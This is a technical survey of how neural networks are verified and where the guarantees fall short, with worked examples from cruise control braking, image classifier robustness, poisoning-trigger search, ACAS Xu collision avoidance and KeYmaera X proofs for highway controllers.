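Demarchi and colleagues believe that verification and testing can give reasonable confidence in a network only if the whole process that produced it is already "bullet-proofed". They assume that rigorous design has kept errors to a minimum in the choice of scenarios, the simulations, the data collection and the training. This is fair for a paper meant to demonstrate a tool, although their own random data would hardly meet the assumption. It also sets aside the errors that concern Viot and colleagues.

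### A second model that checks the first

Viot and colleagues propose a way to catch some of those errors while the car is driving. Engineers build a second model of the same situation, based on different mathematics, and the car's computer checks the safety property under both. If the results disagree, the computer starts a recovery action. Viot implemented detection and recovery in the ACC experiment.

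In the night-time example, the second model could be the radar equation. At a true gap of 15 m:

1. The estimator returns 25 m, and the braking network computes an acceleration of −1.5.
2. The radar equation returns 15 m.
3. A monitoring program checks "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m" with each of these gaps. At 25 m the property does not apply, so −1.5 is acceptable. At 15 m it is not.
4. The program takes the disagreement as a sign that one of the models is wrong and starts the recovery action.

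A simple recovery action is to rerun the braking network on the smaller of the two gaps. At 15 m the network returns −3, the same as by day.

In this example, the radar provides all the new protection. The check with the estimator's gap can never fail, because the braking network computes its output from that same gap, and the verifier has already proved the property for every gap the network might receive.

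With this recovery action, the combination has a useful guarantee. Suppose the true gap is at most 20 m, at least one of the two models returns it exactly, and neither returns a negative number. If the monitoring program lets an acceleration through, that acceleration satisfies the property for both gaps, including the true one, so it is −2 or below. If the program intervenes, the smaller gap is no larger than the true one. It therefore lies between 0 and 20 m, and the original proof guarantees that the network returns −2 or below. The engineers now have the property they wanted, about the true gap, on condition that one model is right. (If the better model is half a metre out, the guarantee weakens slightly, to −1.95.)

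A simpler design would always use the smaller gap, without the check. It has the same guarantee but brakes more often than necessary. If the estimator returns 35 m and the radar 28 m, the simpler design brakes at 1.2 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s², whereas the monitoring program would not intervene because the property isn't at risk of being violated.

### Errors that both models share

The weak point is the condition that one model is right. If the true gap is 15 m and the models return 25 m and 27 m, the acceleration of −1.5 passes both checks and the program does nothing.

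How often both models overstate the gap at once depends on whether they tend to err in the same situations. Suppose each dangerously overstates the gap in one situation out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both do so at once in one situation out of a million. If one model also errs in a tenth of the situations where the other does, both err at once in one situation out of 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers would need an enormous amount of driving data to tell these two cases apart.

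Two components that use different mathematics can still fail for the same reason. For example, two networks with different architectures may both fail at night if they learned from the same daytime pictures. The radar equation complements the estimator better than a second network would, because it doesn't depend on pictures. Even so, heavy snow on the front of the car might affect both the camera and the radar, and neither would detect that the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed.

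Some members of the group had already tried to make networks recognise situations they hadn't learned. *Fault tolerance to detect undesirable neural network behavior* (Lussier, Schon and colleagues, 2017) suggested either using several diverse networks or giving a network an extra output that recognises outliers. *Fault Tolerant Deep Neural Networks for Detection of Unrecognizable Situations* (Lussier, Schon and colleagues, 2018) proposed varying how networks learn, to recognise unlearned inputs and prevent misclassifications.

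An outlier output could flag a night picture as unfamiliar without a radar. It would be less useful if the training data contained night pictures labelled with the wrong gaps, because night would then look familiar. A comparison with the radar could catch the error in both cases, but it needs a second way to measure the same quantity. For many tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody can write down an equation like the radar's.

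### False alarms and the recovery action

The check can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the true gap is 20.5 m, the estimator returns 21 m and the radar returns 19 m. The braking network computes −1.9, which is fine at the true gap but breaks the property at 19 m, so the program raises an alarm over ordinary measurement noise. But if the estimator returns 40 m and the radar returns 22 m, at least one of those distances is wrong by at least 9 m, and the program raises no alarm because the property doesn't apply at either gap.

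Engineers can add a tolerance, for example by raising an alarm only when the acceleration exceeds the limit by more than 0.2 m/s². This removes the false alarm at 21 m, but the alarm will then miss overestimates of up to 2 m when the true gap is 20 m.

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up. A program that runs the check ten times a second runs it 36,000 times an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 checks means roughly one every three hours of driving. The program could wait until three checks in a row disagree, which filters out brief noise, but at 30 m/s the car travels another 6 m between the first check and the third.

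Whether false alarms matter depends on the recovery action. With two models, the program can detect a disagreement but can't determine which model is wrong, so the action has to be reasonably safe in either case. Braking can be dangerous if another car is close behind. Suppose a false alarm occurs at 30 m/s with another car following 10 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The cars collide if the recovery action is to brake at 5 m/s², but braking at 3 m/s² leaves a gap of about 1.6 m at the closest point.

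A milder recovery action is therefore safer when the alarm is false and more dangerous when it is real. With ACC, a driver is still supervising, so the car can brake gently and sound a warning at the same time, whereas a fully autonomous car has no driver to warn.

Sometimes no action will satisfy the specification under both models. Suppose the specification includes a rule like Far0 as well as the braking requirement, and the estimator returns a gap of 120 m while the radar returns 15 m. The car must not brake if the gap is 120 m, but must brake at 2 m/s² or harder if it is 15 m. Verification can't determine which violation would be worse, so the engineers have to decide that in advance.

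## Image classifiers: robustness properties that miss what was intended

The cruise control properties were about quantities with a physical meaning, such as speeds and distances. An image classifier receives thousands of pixel values, and no single pixel has much to do with whether the picture shows a dog. Researchers therefore mostly verify the robustness property from the first section, often called *local robustness* because it concerns only small changes to one given picture. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, count robustness among the most common properties in the field. One attraction, according to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), is that researchers can state it without describing a set of images such as "all pictures of dogs".

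Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write the property like this:

for every image x: if d(x\*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x\*)

Here x\* is the given picture, f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and d is a distance between images. The images within ε of x\* form a *ball* of radius ε around it. A common choice for d is the largest change in any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.03, all the pixels may change at once, each becoming up to 0.03 lighter or darker.

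The formula compares f(x) with f(x\*), which is the network's own label for the picture and may be wrong. A classifier that always outputs "cat" is therefore robust around every picture, whatever the radius. If a network classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, a verifier may well prove that the network is robust around that picture, which guarantees the wrong label throughout the ball.

The obvious correction is to replace f(x\*) with the label a person gave the picture. The network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier can prove this stricter property. If one test picture in ten shows a cat, the classifier that always answers "cat" scores only 10%. But the property applies the person's label to every image in the ball, and nobody has looked at any of them except x\*.

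### Changes outside the ball

Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the right changes some pixels at its edge from black to white, so the distance is 1, far outside a ball of radius 0.03. Dimming the whole picture by a tenth takes the white pixels from 1 to 0.9, which is also outside the ball. A robustness proof for that ball doesn't cover either change, or rain on the lens, or a breed of dog that was missing from the training data.

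Ideally, a specification would cover all the images that a network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions verifiers can handle are too small to include the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes this approach as "extremely overfitted".

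Engineers can add some of the missing changes. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest specifying invariants, which are changes to the input that must not affect the output. For a pedestrian detector, moving a picture one pixel to the right is an invariant that is easy to write as a formula over pixels. They also list snow, but engineers would first have to specify how snow changes a picture.

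### Other classes inside the ball

With a larger radius, the ball can include images that truly belong to another class, and the specification then requires the wrong label for them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

At 0.4, the largest radius they used, an attacker can fade a white stroke by dimming it to 0.6 and lightening the black around it to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of 0.2. A new stroke on an untouched black background can have a contrast of 0.4, twice that of the faded one. At a radius of 0.5, no network can be robust around both a 3 and a 5 and still give them different labels, because a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the ball around every picture.

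One of the researchers altered 50 test digits by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. A program tried the same on 100 digits by looking for the most similar picture of another digit. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit, which happened for 88% of the handmade images and 37% of the program's.

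The team then tried these images on a network that another group had certified. For 87% of the test digits, that group had proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4. The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but its label matched the one people gave for only 63%. For the handmade images, the match was 12%. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the specification requires the network to keep labelling an image as a 3 even after somebody has turned it into a 5.

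These are worst cases at a very permissive radius. At 0.3, people changed their answer for only 26% of the handmade images. But training for robustness may also do harm. Among the images within 0.3 that people had relabelled (a few dozen at most), an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none.

A smaller radius helps with digits, but with photographs the distance measure itself is a problem. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with random noise that people can't see. By a standard measure, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, both versions were equally far from the original. A ball around the original that includes all noise of this size therefore also includes the pineapple image.

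A better distance would put every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to build a perfect classifier, which would give each new picture the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

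Sometimes a slightly altered image of a 0 looks like a 6. A network that answers "6" violates the robustness property, but its answer is sensible. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such counterexamples false positives and measures how common they are.

They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with a radius of 0.03. The networks and radii came from the annual verification competition, and they picked 1,000 images at random from each dataset. Since no expert could review thousands of counterexamples, they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead, with nine members for the digits and 13 for the photographs. A label was normally acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, assigned it, so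 an ambiguous image could have several acceptable labels. A counterexample was a false positive if the tested network gave it an acceptable label.

By this measure, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The rates that the paper itself gives, 6.9% and 1.95%, are for only one network and one radius from each collection. For these two cases, the team also checked the ensemble's verdicts by eye:

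| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by eye | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives by eye | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which doesn't match the counts it reports. The ensemble missed more than half of the false positives on MNIST and about three quarters on CIFAR-10, so the rates for the other networks are probably also too low. Still, people judged roughly nine out of ten counterexamples to be real mistakes, which is a fairly good result for local robustness at these radii.

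Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to let the network give any label the ensemble accepted for the original picture. If a digit could pass for a 4 or a 9, the network could give either answer anywhere in the ball. On the MNIST network in the table, this reduced the false positives to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%, again as judged by people.

They conclude that standard robustness can prevent a verifier from declaring a network trustworthy when experts would trust it. That can happen, but it was rare in this study. Relaxing the property raised the number of pictures with a successful proof only from 294 to 307, out of 993. For most of the other pictures whose first counterexample was a false positive, the verifier probably found a genuine one instead. The study also covers only failed proofs, so it can't detect the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found, where a proof succeeds because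 the network keeps a label it should have changed.

### Why "pedestrian" is not a condition on pixels

Engineers use balls because they can't specify the class directly, for example by requiring the label "pedestrian" for every image that shows a pedestrian. To check that requirement, the verifier would need a condition on the pixels that is true of exactly those images.

Salay and Czarnecki show how quickly attempts to define a pedestrian fail. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places is almost certainly a pedestrian, but so is someone in a wheelchair who is missing an arm and whose head is hidden behind something. It is reasonable to require that a pedestrian be less than 8 feet tall, but most dogs and dustbins are too. Partial conditions like these don't define the class, but they can help check a detector, for instance by rejecting a "pedestrian"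 10 feet tall.

A formula can contain the word "leg", but a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. For the braking network, "a gap of at most 20 m" was a range for a single number. Setting a range for each pixel doesn't pick out pedestrians in the same way, because they wear dark or light coats and can stand anywhere in the picture. Ranges wide enough to include them all would also include an empty street.

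### Letting something else supply the definition

Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as the missing definition. Engineers train a *specification network*, g, only to recognise stop signs. They then ask the verifier to prove the following about the network f that controls the car:

for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier translates both networks into one set of constraints and searches for an image on which g detects a stop sign and f does not slow down. The team implemented this by modifying Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing its core.

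The property covers stop signs of any size and at any angle, as long as g recognises them, rather than only small changes to a known photograph. But it assumes that g is right. If g doesn't recognise signs with snow on them, the proof can still succeed even if f ignores those signs. A specification network that always answered "no" would make the property true of every f. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. This makes shared errors less likely but can't exclude them, as with the two estimates of the gap in the cruise control example.

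They tested a simpler property of this kind, in which the classifier must recognise a particular digit or traffic sign whenever the specification network does. The classifiers had only 30 to 36 hidden neurons, and the traffic sign images measured 16 × 16 pixels. The verifier proved the property for all the traffic sign networks, which they attribute to the low resolution. On the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

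Such counterexamples can be meaningless, because "every image" includes patterns that look like random noise. The team addresses this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It usually reproduces images similar to its training data better than others, so engineers can limit the property to images it reproduces well, though they then depend on the autoencoder too.

Geng and colleagues take the definition of a class from the classifier. Their specifications are activation patterns, which list which neurons must be on and which must be off. In the braking network, the pattern "h1 and h2 both on" covers every gap below 20 m, while a ball of radius 1 m around a recorded gap of 10 m covers only 9 to 11 m. On MNIST, their patterns covered 84% of the data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* suggests that a pattern shared by all the data in a class could serve as a machine-checkable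 definition of that class.

This has the same weakness as f(x\*), because the definition comes from the network under test. If a network has learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, its pattern for "wolf" may include pictures of dogs in snow. A proof that every image with this pattern gets the label "wolf" would then guarantee that the network mislabels those dogs.

*CAMUS* (2019) uses a simulator instead. Engineers describe a scene, including where any pedestrians are, and the simulator turns the description into a picture. The verifier analyses the simulator and the network together, so "pedestrian" means exactly the pixels the simulator draws for one. An expert can also read the descriptions and notice gaps, such as a lack of night scenes. But the proof holds only for the simulator's pedestrians, and it does not show that real ones look similar enough for it to apply to them.

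### Searching for poisoning triggers

Some attacks are easier to specify because they consist of particular pixels. To poison a network, an attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to a target label. The trained network then works normally on pictures without the trigger, but gives the target label to pictures with it.

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues express the absence of triggers as a property that existing verifiers can check. They assume that a trigger has the same size, position and pixel values in every picture. A network counts as poisoned if some trigger of this type produces the target label on all but at most k pictures in a finite test set.

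For each picture, their algorithm goes through every trigger position and every label. It uses a verifier to search for pixel values that would produce that label, then tries any resulting trigger on the other pictures. In a 24 × 24 picture, a 3 × 3 trigger has 484 possible positions, so ten labels require up to 4,840 searches per picture. If more than k pictures yield no working trigger, the algorithm returns "poisoning free".

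That verdict would rule out every combination of pixel values in a square of the chosen size, without anyone having to guess what the attacker drew. It would not rule out a larger trigger, a trigger that changes position from picture to picture, or a faint tint over the whole image. It would apply only to the test pictures, and it would be a proof only if no search had timed out, because the algorithm treats a timeout as proof that no trigger exists.

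No network in the paper received this verdict. The algorithm found triggers in two small networks that the team had poisoned. These triggers worked on about 95 to 97% of pictures, although they didn't always match the original trigger. The algorithm also found a trigger in a network trained on clean data, and this trigger produced the answer "2" for 57% of pictures on one clean network and 68% on another. The settings made such a result likely, because the team used 16 test pictures and allowed 15 exceptions, so a trigger that worked on a single picture was enough to end the search. Finding a trigger therefore reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data.

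For networks too large for the verifier, Sun and colleagues looked for triggers in a smaller network trained on the same data, then tried them on the larger one. On the larger digit networks, these triggers worked on 40 to 81% of pictures. This is a sensible way to find triggers, but a proof that the smaller network has none would not by itself show that the larger network has none.

### What local robustness is good for

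Despite these gaps, researchers put much work into local robustness because the failures it excludes are real. A network with an excellent test score may change its answer after a change to the pixels that nobody can see, and attackers can calculate such changes. A 28 × 28 picture with 256 shades of grey has more than 10⁷⁰⁰ neighbours within a radius of 0.03, and a proof covers all of them, provided that rounding in the deployed network doesn't invalidate it.

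The property is also more precise than "recognises pedestrians", because it leaves nothing to judgement once someone has chosen the picture, the distance measure and the radius. Engineers can usually avoid including pictures that belong to other classes by choosing a radius at which people see no difference. The guarantee is then narrow but rarely wrong, and engineers can test for rotation and bad weather separately.

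Comparing with the network's own label is still useful. Mangal and Păsăreanu, in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, recommend checking robustness around each picture as it arrives, when nobody knows the true label. If an attacker has altered a picture by at most ε, the original lies in the ball of radius ε around the altered version. If the network is robust in that ball, it gives both pictures the same label, so the attack has failed.

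If the check fails, the system has to stop or ask a person, so false alarms interrupt it needlessly. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore start with a fast, incomplete check. If that fails, a second program looks for a counterexample, and a slow, exact check runs only if the second program finds none. In their two case studies, the exact check was rarely necessary. A label that passes the check can still be wrong, because a network can robustly misclassify a dog as a cat.

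## Aircraft and highway collision avoidance: from a verified network to a safe control loop

A robustness proof concerns one picture and one answer. A controller for an aircraft or a car makes a new decision every second or less, and each decision changes the situation for the next one. The controller and the vehicle form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the other over time. A network can satisfy its specification at every step and still lead to a collision. The clearest example is ACAS Xu, the family of aircraft networks from the first section.

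### What the ACAS Xu networks replace

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer system intended to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). Engineers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. The 45 networks in an early prototype need less than 3 MB in total.

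The system uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs determine which network the system runs. The time has nine values and the previous advisory has five, so there are 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

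*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues did not think this was enough, so they wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with their own verifier, Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
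|---|---|---|
| 1: if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4: if the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | proved for all |
| 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | proved |
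| 7: if the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | out of time |
| 8: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region of inputs | 1 for each | proved |

The counterexample to Property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 is a less clear case. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, and someone then decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. That decision may well be right, but it means the developers found out what they wanted from the network only after the verifier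 had returned the counterexamples.

Property 3, the one people usually quote, is weaker than it seems. It requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but it doesn't require the turn to be in the right direction or to start early enough. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

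Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question for the same 45 networks. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed
- the aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and receives a new advisory every second
- it turns at exactly the advised rate
- it follows each advisory immediately
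- its sensors have no errors

In a real flight, the intruder may turn, and a pilot who takes five seconds to respond to a strong turn advisory will be 15 degrees behind the heading in this model. Leaving out these possibilities makes a safety proof less valuable, but it makes a collision in the model stronger evidence against the system, which should at least work under ideal conditions.

Bak and Tran also altered the system slightly. Before running a network, the altered system rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a program can simply run it on each one instead of analysing its layers. They counted any state in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally, with no vertical separation, as a near mid-air collision. Their algorithm works backwards from these states:

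1. It divides the collision states into small sets. With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them, covering every relative position, heading, speed and previous advisory.
2. For each set, it computes exactly where both aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks at the grid points in that earlier set and discards those where the system would have issued a different advisory.
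4. It repeats this from the remaining states, one second at a time.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If the algorithm gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

This encounter comes from the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If these avoid the collision, the program halves one of the grid spacings and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that the procedure ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system. The safety proof does not apply to the original system, because the original networks may give different advice between grid points.

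### Encounters that the networks got wrong

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the whole range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. They describe four encounters, all of which end in a collision with the original networks:

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
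| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | kept advising a right turn in the final seconds |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn late in the encounter |

In the encounter at 114 ft/s, the system *caused* the collision. The aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path. Based on the starting positions and speeds in the paper, the two would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart if neither had turned. Regulators and engineers often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions in simulations with and without them. A system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions, even if it causes a few new ones.

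In the encounter at 964 ft/s, the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they reached the same altitude, so they broke the 500 ft limit by only 1.5 ft.

The slow intruder exposed a mistake in how the engineers encoded the intruder's direction for the network. They used an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of this range mean "directly behind". When the intruder moved smoothly across that line, the input jumped by 360 degrees and the advised turn switched sides. Bak and Tran think this probably caused the collision. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump, but the engineers would have to retrain the networks.

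Random simulation also finds collisions, but not all kinds. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude under the same assumptions, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. The own aircraft flew no faster than 452 ft/s in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. With changing altitudes, only about seven in 150 million encounters ended in a collision.

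Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of speeds. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, the rounded system avoids every collision. The proof took 32 minutes. One way to use it would be to fly the rounded system instead of the original. However, the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each get 2,400 ft closer between checks, so they could cross the collision circle, which has a 500 ft radius, without the analysis detecting it. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

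These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the systems aircraft eventually carry. Researchers have had more success with simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents closed-loop proofs for two notional systems, one giving vertical advisories and the other horizontal. The method can allow for pilot delay and sensor errors. But the horizontal proof covered only one pair of fixed speeds and, according to Bak and Tran, took 227 hours of processor time.

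### How fast the braking network can stop

A short calculation for the braking network also shows that a verified network does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The verifier has proved that a ≤ −2 at every gap up to 20 m. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, the network recomputes its output continuously, and the brakes respond at once.

In a short time dt, the gap d shrinks by v·dt and the speed falls by |a|·dt. Dividing one by the other gives

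v·dv = |a|·dd

so each metre of travel reduces v²/2 by |a|. The network starts braking at 40 m. The most it can remove before the gap reaches zero is therefore the area under the graph of |a|:

∫ |a| dd from 0 to 40 = 0.1 · 40²/2 + 0.1 · 20²/2 = 80 + 20 = 100 m²/s²

The car avoids a collision only if v²/2 is at most 100 when braking starts, so its speed must be at most √200, or about 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). At 20 m/s, v²/2 is 200. Braking removes only half of this before the car reaches the obstacle, so the car hits it at about 14.1 m/s, even though the network satisfies its specification throughout.

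The property alone guarantees even less. Braking at 2 m/s² stops a car within 20 m only if its initial speed is at most √(2 × 2 × 20) = √80, or about 8.9 m/s. Another network proved to have the same property might therefore fail to stop a car that is going faster than this when the gap reaches 20 m.

These figures also depend on the brakes. If worn brakes deliver only four fifths of the commanded braking, the car's squared speed falls by 80 m²/s² instead of 100, and the highest safe speed drops to 12.6 m/s. A speed limit of 14 m/s derived from the ideal equations would then be too high, and no analysis of the network would reveal the mistake.

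A stronger property of the same kind would not help much, because the speed is not an input to the network. What matters is whether the car can still stop. If its brakes can deliver B m/s², it can stop within the gap d exactly when

v² ≤ 2·B·d

With B = 6, the strongest braking the network outputs, a car at 40 m can stop from speeds up to √480 ≈ 21.9 m/s. At speeds between 14.1 and 21.9 m/s, the car therefore crashes under the network's control, although full braking would have stopped it in time.

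### Proving an abstract controller first

One response is for the verifier to compute every state that the network and the car together could reach over time. A cruise control should be safe on a trip of any length, but Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such proofs cover a fixed period, usually seconds rather than minutes or hours.

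Their alternative uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for proving statements about systems that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, a model of a car contains the controller's rule for choosing an acceleration and the differential equations for the car's position and speed. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

The network does not appear in the first proof at all. Engineers begin with an abstract controller, called a *control envelope*, which does not pick one acceleration but permits a whole range of them in each state. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if the car could still stop by braking fully after T seconds, the longest time before the controller runs again. In the notation of the braking network, and ignoring cases where the car stops within those T seconds,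 the condition is

(v + a·T)² ≤ 2·B·(d − v·T − a·T²/2)

The left side is the square of the speed after T seconds, and the bracketed term on the right is the remaining gap. This is the stopping condition above, applied T seconds ahead.

The safety proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every control cycle preserves. For this envelope, the invariant is that the gap is positive and v² ≤ 2·B·d. Full braking preserves it, and the envelope permits other accelerations only when they preserve it too. The invariant therefore holds throughout a trip of any length.

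It remains to connect the network to the envelope. An existing method, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that states which outputs are acceptable in each state. The engineers then ask a verifier to prove the following:

for every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's output is one that the envelope permits

Teuber and colleagues prove that if this holds, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for an unlimited time. The verifier only has to analyse the network once, without tracking the car over time, because the condition already accounts for its motion.

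The braking network fails this test. With B = 6, T = 0.5 s, a gap of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the car can still stop, since 400 is less than 480. But the network returns an acceleration of zero, so half a second later the gap is 30 m and the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop. A verifier would return this state or a similar one as a counterexample.

The condition contains squares, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic. This algorithm approximates the curves with straight lines and divides the problem into linear pieces for an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples may be false, because the lines don't match the curves exactly. But each one lies in a region where every ReLU stays in one of its two cases, so the network reduces to a linear formula and an exact solver can check the original condition there. For ReLU networks within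 stated input ranges, Mosaic is sound and complete. On a cruise control example, it took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or find all its counterexample regions.

### Networks that advise pilots to climb or descend

The main test case was a vertical collision avoidance system, whose networks have 270 ReLUs each and advise pilots to climb or descend. Other researchers had already proved that a suitable envelope was safe. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory, for encounters with an intruder aircraft in level flight.

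Two passed, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one encounter, the system has advised a climb of at least 1,500 ft per minute, and the network then advises a descent of at least that rate. This leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later, which a different advisory would have avoided.

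The two successful proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and when the team let the intruder climb or descend, it found counterexamples for those two networks as well. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact step, because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

### Two highway networks

Two members of the team then applied the method to a car on a highway, a case study set by the organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference, who supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models two cars in a single lane. The car in front may brake or accelerate arbitrarily within its physical limits. The controlled car may take up to T seconds to react, and its brakes may work below their maximum strength but never below a guaranteed minimum.

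When the controlled car is behind, it must stay far enough back that the cars would not touch if both braked to a stop, even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum. Suppose both are travelling at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at 5 m/s² and the controlled car is guaranteed only 4 m/s². The front car needs 90 m to stop and the controlled car needs 112.5 m, so the controlled car must keep 22.5 m behind, plus a car's length and the distance it covers before it reacts. KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe for any such values, provided the controlled car can always brake at least as hard as the guaranteed minimum. If ice reduces its braking to 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop, and the theorem no longer applies to it because its braking is below the assumed minimum.

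Before verifying any network, Prebet and colleagues found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match the specification. In the specification, the controller chooses between braking, holding the car's speed and accelerating, but the networks raised or lowered a *target* speed. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the "brake" action lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still accelerated. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to these networks.

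They therefore trained a new network that brakes and accelerates directly. The verifier took 3.6 hours and returned almost 15,000 counterexample regions. Violating the envelope doesn't always cause a crash, since the car in front may not do the worst thing possible, so the team ran simulations starting from these regions. In ordinary simulated traffic, they observed 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When the front car made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

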